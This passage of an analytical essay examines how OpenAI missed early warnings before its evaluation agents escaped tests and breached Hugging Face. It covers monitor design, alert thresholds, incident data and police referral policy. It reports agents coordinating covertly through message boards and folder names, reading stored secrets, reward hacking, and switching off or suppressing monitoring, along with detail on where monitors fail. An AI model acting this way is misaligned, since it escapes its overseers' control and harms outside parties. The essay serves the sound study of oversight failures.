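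Agents had left traces on the package server even earlier, beginning with an unexpected file dated 20 April. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking for a file that its task required. Other agents found the note and added their own, and these grew into the message board. OpenAI reconstructed this history afterwards, and its report does not suggest that anyone noticed before late May. The team that noticed did so more than six weeks before the intrusion.

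Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, conflated two events by summarising OpenAI's report as showing that the company saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. The report does not record what the team involved in May decided or whom it told, and the advice to carry on dates from 27 June.

### Why an outage stopped work when a port sweep did not

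On 27 June the responders could easily explain the port sweep, because a sweep during a hacking test looks like one of the benign triggers that security analysts dismiss every day. This would account for their advice, although OpenAI has not given their reasons. But it explained only part of what they had found. Agents were also using the package server to exchange messages and move through the network, neither of which OpenAI had intended.

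No such explanation was available on 5 July. The server had failed, other research depended on it, and responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised.

The outage also reduced what OpenAI would lose by pausing, which in the earlier formula helps determine how likely an accident must look before a manager pauses. Because the server was already down, OpenAI lost very little by pausing, and the harm from leaving the fault alone fell on OpenAI itself. On 27 June, a pause would have interrupted a running test, and much of the harm from continuing fell on a company that knew nothing about it.

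The responders acted quickly on 5 July, but they treated the problem as a fault in the server. They removed the shared credential, blocked the weak points they had found, and told the software's maker about the flaw. This removed one route but did not change what the agents had learned to do. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and less than 47 hours later agents were on the public internet again. OpenAI had trained some of them during the weeks when the message board existed, and on 8 July they set up a new board in a different form.

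Security alerts, like outages, can stop work. On 19 July one did so before anyone at OpenAI had connected the tests with Hugging Face. Responders had already dealt with one takeover of the package server, and the new alert concerned credentials linked to the same service, so it would have been harder to dismiss as normal test activity a second time.

Even so, responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the tool raised the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and took control of a machine outside their test environment.

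### Too much data to follow

Four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, and that the tests run so fast and produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. Advocates of selective reporting would expect this explanation, which appeared in a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked her to describe them.

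The amount of data cannot explain the decision on 27 June, when staff picked out the alert, investigated it and identified the source. It is a more plausible explanation for why nobody noticed agents repeatedly using the internet from 8 to 19 July. But OpenAI also had a gap in its monitoring, because its programme for reading models' written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work rather than research runs like these. Raising a reporting threshold would not have closed that gap, since a threshold only filters what a monitor has already flagged.

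The logs were hard to read even for investigators who knew what had happened. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, using AI agents to help examine the data. According to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), METR listed the volume of logs and activity they had not captured among the limits of its inquiry.

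OpenAI's later analysis points to a cheap way of choosing which runs to read first. The hacking test has 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22 per cent. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

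Reviewers who read only the runs on unsolved tasks would have skipped more than three-quarters of the tasks and still covered nearly all of those discussed on the board. OpenAI found this pattern in hindsight, and reading one run closely may still take hours. But OpenAI could have listed the unsolved tasks from their scores, without reading any logs.

When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the intrusion, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant. But the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, had risen sharply. A metric that gave every case equal weight would not have shown this increase.

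### Knowledge that did not reach the leaders

In its own report, OpenAI puts more weight on the breakdown in escalation. Because of that breakdown, the leaders who handled the takeover on 5 July did not know what the May team had seen.

Like the May team, the on-call incident response staff who investigated the port sweep could have told them. These staff had identified the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders of incident response still did not know what their staff had found.

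This probably affected the repair. A leader who knows only that a server has been taken over has good reason to fix it and restart. If she also knows that agents in separate tests have been exchanging messages for weeks, she has reason to ask why, and whether they will do it again on the new server.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood the July intrusion mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the cause was misalignment, meaning that models had resorted to methods their developers did not want. OpenAI had no settled procedure for agents that repeatedly get past their limits, whereas security teams have standard remedies for a compromised server. The company also acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of incident.

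The explanation is convincing because it fits both the repair of 5 July and the quick return to testing. It is also the least damaging account for OpenAI's executives, since if it is true, no leader both understood the danger and chose to continue.

### Pressure to release models on time

A New York Times investigation, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the intrusion because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to run as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and according to the employees, the company added no security measures. Two employees also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that managers brushed the concerns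 aside or acted too slowly.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its report should be read with some caution, but its reporters saw the messages themselves.

These emails are the best evidence that a warning reached people with the power to act and failed because of a deadline. But the employees were warning about monitoring in general, before anyone had seen the message board. The model that mainly drove the intrusion was also a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a launch date cannot directly explain why its tests continued after 27 June. The deadline may have had an earlier effect, because if executives put off better monitoring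 to save time, they also reduced the number of warnings anyone would receive in May and June.

*OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, Mediafax's summary of a later Reuters investigation, cites five people who said that executives and the board had heard other security concerns. Most were about too many staff having access to code and internal documents, which has little to do with agents escaping from tests. A more relevant complaint was that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change. OpenAI said that it regularly reviews the security of its internal tools and keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems.

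### How the three positions fare

Advocates of wide reporting can argue that a written report in May would have helped the responders on 27 June. The responders knew that agents in one evaluation were misusing the package server. The report would have shown them that agents had done the same a month earlier, in other work, and had already reached the internet. That pattern would have been much harder to dismiss as part of a hacking test. But someone would have had to search for the report, and OpenAI did not always act promptly on the reports it received. When Patrick Wardle, a software analyst, and his colleagues reported a serious flaw in ChatGPT through the company's official channel in September, they made no progress until he contacted friends at OpenAI and its head of information security.

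The case for a higher alert threshold is weaker. OpenAI's report mentions only three security alerts between late June and 19 July. It does not give the number of other alerts the responders handled then, so overload remains possible, but there is no sign that anyone missed an alert because the queue was crowded. A higher threshold might even have removed the most useful early alert, because a team trying to reduce false alarms would exclude events like a port sweep during a hacking test. The argument for ranking still holds, since reviewers could have used the unsolved tasks to decide where to look in the logs.

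The authority camp is right about the employees' emails. Executives knew of the concern and could have delayed the tests, but they had a commercial reason to reject it. More authority alone would not have helped on 27 June. The responders could have recommended a stop but judged it unnecessary, and a more senior person with the same judgement would have reached the same answer. It would have been more useful to have a written rule requiring a pause whenever an agent communicated across test boundaries, because nobody would then have had to work out that Saturday whether this case was dangerous.

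On this evidence, OpenAI mainly needed a rule of that kind and a record of earlier sightings that responders could search. Both conclusions rest on a single case, and most of the detail comes from OpenAI, whose own decisions are in question.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has added misalignment to its existing plan for responding to AI safety incidents. It is naming the teams that must take part in a response, in addition to the list of behaviours that staff must escalate. It is also setting thresholds for bad behaviour during training that will determine whether staff contain a model at once, correct it during the run or wait until the next run.

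Other changes address the slow response of 19 July. Staff began stopping the hacking tests that afternoon, but they did not shut down all work on the family of research models until 23 July, and on 29 July they found another version still running. OpenAI is building a tool to find and halt tests across the company by type of agent, task or workload. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if paged staff do not respond.

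If OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for dismissing severe alerts had covered the security tool's alerts on 19 July, the tests would have been paused before agents began reading the stored secrets at about 14:43. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so even with the full delay at both stages, staff would have paused the tests at about 13:03.

The same rule might not have changed the outcome on 27 June. Staff who trace a port sweep to a hacking test may decide that the alert was a false positive and let the test run. The list of behaviours that require escalation is therefore the more important reform, because it includes unauthorised coordination between agents, even in a legitimate test. OpenAI says its new monitors would have caught the activity more than a day before the intrusion, but this depends on how well software can sort such signals.

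Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November that the company had also assigned a quarter of its production engineers to work only on security, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). He called this the company's first "security sprint".

In September OpenAI disclosed that new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from gaining access to the internet, and that a review of older activity had found further cases that nobody had detected. It then paused training of its most advanced models. A few days later, according to DT Next, it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Earlier in the year, executives had given employees a release date as a reason not to wait. The July intrusion and the public attention that followed seem to have made OpenAI take such warnings more seriously.

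In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to California's lawsuit as described by Associated Press. One of Reuters' sources had said in July that monitoring systems were disconnected in some earlier tests, although Reuters could not link those cases to the intrusion. If agents can disable a monitor or its alerts, a week without alerts may mean only that the monitor has stopped working. A company whose agents can do this needs to test its monitors regularly with known cases, and OpenAI says it is adding automated probes to do so.

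### Criticism and a lawsuit

Some critics accept OpenAI's timeline but dispute how the incident has been described. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to saying the agents were "going rogue" because the phrase presents their autonomy as the cause and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the test conditions. Agents learn in training to persist with difficult tasks, and OpenAI gave these agents considerable freedom to decide how to do so.

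The technical report supports much of this. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) highlights the report's finding that OpenAI had sometimes rewarded models in training for succeeding by unintended methods. One agent obtained the hidden program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received full credit. These rewards were a cause that better handling of alerts in June would not have removed.

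Others doubt that the August report was complete. In late September, engineers and researchers published an independent report describing further behaviour during the incident, including attempts by OpenAI's agents to send messages to Anthropic's Claude.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI over the attack, calls it "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that it constantly supervised its tests (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

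Bonta also says that the intrusion was one of 80 known incidents. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. If that is correct, outsiders had seen at most about a third of them. OpenAI disputes the state's description of its conduct, and Pusateri points to the technical and independent reports published since July.

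According to Infobae, Altman told a conference in November that the intrusion was a complete mistake, but he defended releasing models step by step, arguing that some risks appear only when people use a product in the real world. That argument has little bearing on the July intrusion, because the model most responsible for it was an internal prototype and warnings about its tests had appeared inside the company for weeks.

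How OpenAI treats its staff may affect how many such warnings it receives in future. At the start of October, news broke that it had dismissed three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the intrusion. Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, says the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR.

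OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information and it found a pattern of misconduct. It has not given details and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the investigation. The public evidence does not show who is right. The three wrote in an open letter that the dismissals had made current employees afraid to speak up. If that is true, OpenAI may lose warnings like the ones its employees sent before the intrusion, whatever the reasons for the dismissals.

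### Test incidents at Anthropic

Other companies also learned late what their agents had done. Sabin reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. The New York Times adds Google to the list and says the attacks happened without the companies' knowledge. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, a research group, told the newspaper that OpenAI's security and training practices were especially poor, but that its rivals were not much better.

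Neither article explains how Anthropic discovered its own incidents, so it is unclear whether an alert, a staff member or an outside victim first revealed them. If Anthropic did not know of the attacks when they happened, its monitoring failed at the same point as OpenAI's did between 11 and 19 July. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted other companies to re-examine their old tests. If so, the disclosure helped to uncover other serious incidents that the companies' own monitoring had missed.

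## Whether software can do the sorting

The case for a short queue depends on the fact that no company running agents on OpenAI's scale has enough staff to read everything the agents write. If another AI model can read every session and pass only the worst to human reviewers, a company can monitor widely without overwhelming them, and the number of signals it collects matters much less.

### How a model sorts sessions

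OpenAI monitors its coding agents with a language model that receives the full record of a session, including the agent's instructions, what it saw, the commands it ran and its written reasoning. The monitor looks for particular kinds of misbehaviour, such as uploading files to the public internet or calling another copy of the model to get round a restriction, and assigns each case a severity level. Only the higher-severity cases go to people, within 30 minutes. The monitor needs the full record because most steps look harmless on their own. Copying a file, for example, is harmless in nearly every session, and only the rest of the record shows whose file it was and where it went.

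Having a large model read every session is expensive, so OpenAI has since divided the work into stages. In the first stage, according to OpenAI, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of one). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions using progressively more computing power.

A second reader of this kind could make the earlier detector A useful. Detector A flagged 99 dangerous sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, but the team could open only 500. Suppose a stronger model reads all of those alerts first and keeps 95 per cent of the real ones and 2 per cent of the false ones. The team would then receive 94 real alerts and about 200 false ones, and could open them all. Without the stronger model, the team could expect to find about five dangerous sessions.

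The gain depends on the two models making different mistakes. If the second model tends to misclassify the same harmless sessions as detector A, it might keep 20 per cent of the false alerts. The team would then have about 2,100 alerts. If it opened 500 at random, it would find about 22 dangerous sessions, which is still better than five, but most of the dangerous sessions would remain unread.

Monitoring uses a lot of computing power even when it is done in stages. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the model use it covers. Every session adds to the total, whether or not anything goes wrong, so a company has a reason to leave some of its work unmonitored. OpenAI did not tell reporters what share of its total computing it now monitors.

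### About seven alerts a day

In March 2026 OpenAI reported on five months of monitoring the coding agents that its staff use. The monitor processed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of which came from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. It also flagged every case that employees reported independently.

Five months is about 150 days, so the monitor raised about seven moderate alerts a day. If "tens of millions" means between 20 million and 90 million, that is one alert for every 20,000 to 90,000 sessions. For this work, at least, software reduced more sessions than people could read to a number of alerts that a small team can investigate properly.

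How much the monitor missed is harder to tell. The match with employees' reports is some evidence, but its strength depends on how many reports there were. If a monitor misses a fraction *m* of the cases that employees notice, the chance that it nevertheless flags all *n* of the cases they report is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ.

A monitor that misses a quarter of such cases has about a 6 per cent chance of a perfect score on 10 reports. With 100 reports, a monitor that misses only 3 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance, so a perfect score on 100 reports would be much more reassuring than one on 10.

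Even 100 reports would leave out the cases that employees didn't notice and the monitor didn't flag. For example, there might be 200 dangerous sessions, half conspicuous and half subtle, of which the monitor flags all 100 conspicuous ones and 20 subtle ones. If employees report 20 sessions, all conspicuous, the monitor will have flagged every session they reported but missed 80 of the 200.

Checking unflagged sessions at random would not find them easily. If those 80 were scattered among 20 million sessions, a reviewer would have to open about 250,000 to expect to find one. Planting test cases is more practical, because the testers know how many they planted and can count how many the monitor missed. The share of planted cases the monitor caught is therefore more informative than the total number of alerts. But testers can plant only the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of, and in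 July OpenAI's agents passed messages by writing them into folder names.

The March figures also covered only OpenAI's internal coding traffic. The company said it was monitoring 99.9 per cent of that traffic, but this did not include the hacking tests that led to the July intrusion. Even if the figures were accurate, they did not show how agents were behaving in research runs.

### Replays of past failures

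OpenAI has also tested its monitors on failures it already knew about. Earlier in 2026 it paused internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, because the model had misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not predicted. OpenAI then built new safeguards, including a monitor that follows a whole session, and tested them by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

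Some of those judgements are questionable. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to stop in its part of the system, but the command timed out. In another, it tried without good reason to log in to other employees' computing environments, and failed. Both look like near misses, and the company may have graded them by what happened instead of what could have happened. A monitor that graded events the same way would put near misses at the bottom of the queue, although they may be the most useful early warnings.

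A replay is also an inexact test. Models act partly at random and OpenAI could not reconstruct the original conditions perfectly, so the model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour. Several weeks after restoring access, the company had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards, but it had started with deliberately cautious settings and was adjusting them to interrupt people less often. OpenAI said these adjustments did not weaken the safeguards. Any change that removes false alarms can also remove real ones, though, so each new setting should be tested with the same replays. Sidhu and colleagues expect that balancing sensitivity against the burden of alerts will become harder as AI systems grow.

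OpenAI's best-known claim of this kind is that its current monitor, if it had been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The outside investigation makes this fairly easy to believe. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board, and that more than 50 had joined within a few hours of the first message on the evening of 8 July. Many wrote openly about what they had found. If a monitor has a probability *s* of catching each agent, and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches at least one of *n* is

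1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

A monitor that caught only 5 per cent of such agents would have a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one of the first 50. The agents' first successful attack on Hugging Face came early on 11 July, so even an alert the next morning would have come well over a day before it. The 92 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that the monitor's chance of catching each agent is independent, though, because a monitor that did not recognise message boards as a problem might have missed all 50.

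Hindsight could have helped the monitor. For its review of the incident, OpenAI improved its monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) for the types of behaviour that the investigation had uncovered. If the monitor in the claim benefited from that work, it was tested on behaviour it had already been improved to catch. Its success would show that OpenAI can now detect a repeat of the July incident, which is useful, but would be weak evidence that OpenAI could detect something equally dangerous but unfamiliar.

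The claim also leaves out false alarms. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If 20,000 of them stayed within bounds and the monitor wrongly paged staff about 1 per cent, the security team would have received 200 false pages along with the real ones. False pages are especially likely in a hacking test because harmless activity can trigger the monitor. OpenAI reports that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' work on the high-risk hacking tasks as unsafe, but it built those safeguards to catch dangerous hacking in general, not escapes from a test.

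Nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the scope of their work did not include checking its contents or the company's planned repairs. For a convincing test, outsiders would need a version of the monitor built without knowledge of the incident. They would run it on everything the agents did that week, including the harmless sessions, and count the pages it sent. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, so such a test does not seem impossible.

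Even if staff had been paged, they would still have had to stop the test, and responders had chosen not to do that on 27 June. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also assess only what the model writes down.

### Failures that people notice first

Ordinary faults in AI products provide a larger set of cases for comparing software with people. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 at Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for other businesses. The study compared them with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

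| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |

Monitors raised false alarms more often than people did in the AI services, but slightly less often in the other services. People also had to find a larger share of the incidents in the AI services. Raising the monitors' thresholds would have reduced false alarms but left even more incidents for people to find, so Microsoft needed better monitors for its AI services.

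Chen and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference. Nearly half of the AI services (45.9 per cent) were still in development or preview. Engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of cloud service. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 elsewhere. A typical monitor raised an alert if more than 4 per cent of requests failed within an hour. Such a monitor catches a service that stops responding but misses a model that responds promptly with gibberish, because the software records the request as successful.

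Such invalid answers made up 14.5 per cent of the severe AI incidents the researchers studied in detail. Most involved poor-quality responses, and the rest involved filters that let harmful content through or blocked legitimate requests. Users often noticed these faults first.

Monitors did help once an incident had been reported. Of the AI incidents that monitors reported, 90.7 per cent went to the right team at the first attempt, compared with 85.7 per cent of those that people reported. Engineers also resolved incidents faster when monitors reported them, partly because an automatic alert often came with diagnostic data and a link to instructions. One alert listed expired security keys among the errors, so the engineers could see the cause immediately. On average, AI incidents took about 70 per cent longer to resolve than other incidents. Reporting by people can't explain all of that difference,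 because AI incidents also took longer to resolve when monitors detected them.

The 38.3 per cent is not the monitors' miss rate, because people may have reported some faults shortly before a monitor would have flagged them, and neither group includes faults that nobody detected. The data come only from Microsoft and end in early 2024, when most of these monitors tracked errors and delays and did not read what a model had written. Newer monitors that use a language model to read the answers could recognise gibberish, and might catch many of the faults that customers had to report.

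Software that monitors conversations would be less able to catch harm that appears only outside them. If a chatbot gives a plausible but wrong dose of a medicine, the patient or doctor may learn of the mistake days later, and no log will contain the result. Companies and regulators will therefore continue to receive reports from people, and these need sorting too.

### Which reports a regulator should handle first

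The simulation by Cebrian and colleagues concerns that second kind of sorting. In an average month, their imaginary supervisor receives 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised groups of testers and 5 from experts. It can handle half of the work these reports create. An expert's report takes the most effort, typically about 20 units, compared with 4.5 for a user's.

Of the four policies for choosing reports, two rank them by a priority score, which is

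*p* = ln(1 + *a* × *d*),

where *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem, and *d* is the damage it could do. A user's report might have an *a* of 0.7 and a *d* of 100, which gives a score of 4.3. An expert's might have an *a* of 0.3 and a *d* of 500, which gives 5.0. The expert's report goes first, although the user's problem is more than twice as easy to run into.

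Cebrian and colleagues ran each policy 100 times over 15 simulated months, using the first three months to set the supervisor's capacity. The first two columns of figures below show their averages, in arbitrary units, and the third shows the ratio between them.

| Policy | Potential damage per report handled | Effort per report | Damage per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
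| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority with coverage of risk types | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

Ranking by priority looks three times as good as handling reports in order of arrival when measured by damage per report. But it also selects reports that take more work, so the supervisor handles fewer of them, and per unit of effort it is about 2.4 times as good. A policy that covers different types of risk achieves about 95 per cent as much per unit of effort as strict ranking and is less likely to ignore a whole category.

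In a further model, Cebrian and colleagues let people react to how the supervisor treats them. Each group's willingness to report, *I*, changes every month to

*I* + *γ*(*π* − *β*)*I*,

where *π* is the share of the group's reports that the supervisor handles, *β* is the share the group expects it to handle, and *γ* sets how fast people react. *I* cannot fall below 0.5 or rise above 1.5.

Suppose, as an invented example, that everyone expects the supervisor to handle half of their reports, and *γ* is 0.2. If it handles 30 per cent of users' reports, their willingness to report falls by 4 per cent a month. If their reports fall at the same rate, they drop from 25 a month to about 15 after a year. If it handles 90 per cent of experts' reports, their willingness rises by 8 per cent a month and reaches the upper limit in the sixth month. The experts then send more reports and the users fewer,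 even if the underlying problems have not changed.

In the simulation, security problems became rarer as the supervisor dealt with them, while problems with harmful content and users' experience returned. Only ordinary users report those two types in the model, so when users lose interest, the supervisor stops hearing about these problems and might mistake the lack of reports for an improvement.

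The mechanism is plausible, and Shojania gave hospitals the same warning about staff who see no response. But Cebrian and colleagues assumed this reaction instead of observing it. They chose monthly report counts and damage levels that qualitatively resemble earlier research, and they acknowledge that real supervisory bodies are far more complicated.

They also applied the ranking to 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content. They set each conversation's potential damage using ratings from Detoxify, a program that scores text for insults, threats and similar language. The ranking necessarily put the highest-scoring conversations first, but this could not show whether they were the most dangerous. A polite request for help with a biological weapon might score close to zero, well below an angry message about a football match.

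Better software would ease only part of the limit on the supervisor's capacity. A language model could read all 42 reports a month, or 42,000, and group the ones about the same fault. But in the simulation, handling a report means getting something fixed, such as a faulty filter or a weakness in a model, and reading faster does not provide the engineers or the legal power to do that. The supervisor would still have to choose which reports to act on. To guard against a bad ranking, it could reserve part of its capacity for randomly chosen user reports. This would give users some reason to keep writing and would regularly put low-scoring reports in front of a person who might disagree with the score.

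## When AI companies report their users to the authorities

The supervisor in that simulation both receives the reports and chooses among them, but when an AI company reports users to the police, the company sets the threshold and the police deal with the result. Reporting too little can leave police unaware of a future attacker, while reporting too much can send them thousands of cases they can't investigate. OpenAI reported too little, at least in hindsight, in the case of a user in western Canada. Amazon came close to reporting too much when it reported child abuse material it had found in AI training data.

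### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*, which draws on the same investigation, reports that some employees urged the company to call but its leaders decided not to. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

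OpenAI applied its own rule in deciding whether to report the school shooting suspect to police, because laws on AI incidents mostly cover system failures rather than users' plans. It referred a user to police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. OpenAI says it saw no credible or imminent planning by the suspect.

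She kept using ChatGPT after the ban through a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it discovered the account only after police named her as the attacker. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped "sadistic" school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), based on a reporter's review of material from her chat history, describes repeated conversations about firearms between June 2025 and February 2026. So a company that bans a worrying user without telling anyone may also become less able to tell whether the danger is growing.

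On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and brother at home, then five children and a member of staff at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI already had a meeting with provincial officials arranged for the next day. Its representatives did not mention the account at that meeting, and the company did not ask for a police contact until 12 February, according to Canadian Press reporting cited in TVN24's *OpenAI nie powiadomiło policji. Teraz rząd szykuje kroki prawne*. The representatives may not have known about the account.

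Police already knew of her. Officers had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. A referral might therefore have added little, or it might have given them a reason to look again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 users flagged for such conversations will attack someone, and that police are 20 times as likely to have removed guns from the homes of these attackers as from those of other flagged users. For a flagged user with that history, the chance of an attack rises from 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent. OpenAI could see only the conversations, but police could have combined them with her history if they had received a report. This is a reason for a company to report users at a lower level of risk than police would require to act.

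Nobody has established what officers would have done with a referral. British Columbia's attorney general, asked in July about earlier police contact with the family, pointed to the ongoing police investigation and an upcoming coroner's inquest, according to Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI*.

### A looser test for telling the police

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February and came away disappointed. Two days later, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote to Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, that the company had already loosened its criteria for reporting users to the authorities (O'Leary, 2026). A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will refer the case, and mental-health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria,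 O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025.

She dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago", which would put it before the attack. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reported that OpenAI had not told reporters exactly when the change took effect. If the new criteria were in force by the end of 2025, reviewing accounts recently banned for violence might have led OpenAI to report the shooter's account to police in time. A company that lowers its reporting threshold should also apply the new threshold to old cases. CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) reported that Canadian officials later asked OpenAI to do this.

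OpenAI has changed the wording of its test for reporting users less than how it applies the test. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how a case reaches the police. Software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and a small share of cases go to investigators who assess the risk against set criteria. The company notifies police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk. But the June 2025 conversations came almost eight months before the attack, so on a literal reading of "imminent" OpenAI would still not report them. If it would now report that account, its reviewers must be reading the word broadly, and outsiders cannot tell how broadly.

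Federal ministers also asked for a direct line between OpenAI and Canadian police, and O'Leary promised one. According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, Solomon replied that he had not seen a detailed plan for carrying out the company's promises, and Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation. British Columbia Premier David Eby wants a national legal standard for when AI companies must report users. In September, the province's attorney general asked the federal government to strengthen accountability for AI in the Criminal Code, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

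Provincial officials have had trouble getting the records they need to judge OpenAI's decision. The attorney general says the company refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over information about its policies and its products' interactions with the attacker. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (CityNews, 2026) reported in October that the company was contesting that order in court.

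OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. That is a little over two a day from a service with hundreds of millions of users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the looser test made. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. The referral count would be much more informative if the company also reported how many accounts its staff had reviewed and what police found when they followed up.

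### Who pays for a lower threshold

Survivors and victims' families argue that OpenAI should have told police when it closed the account. Families filed seven lawsuits in April and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). The province and the local school board sued in California on 21 September, alleging that the company had identified the danger and chosen to stay silent. No court has tested these allegations, and according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), none has ever applied a duty to warn to an AI company.

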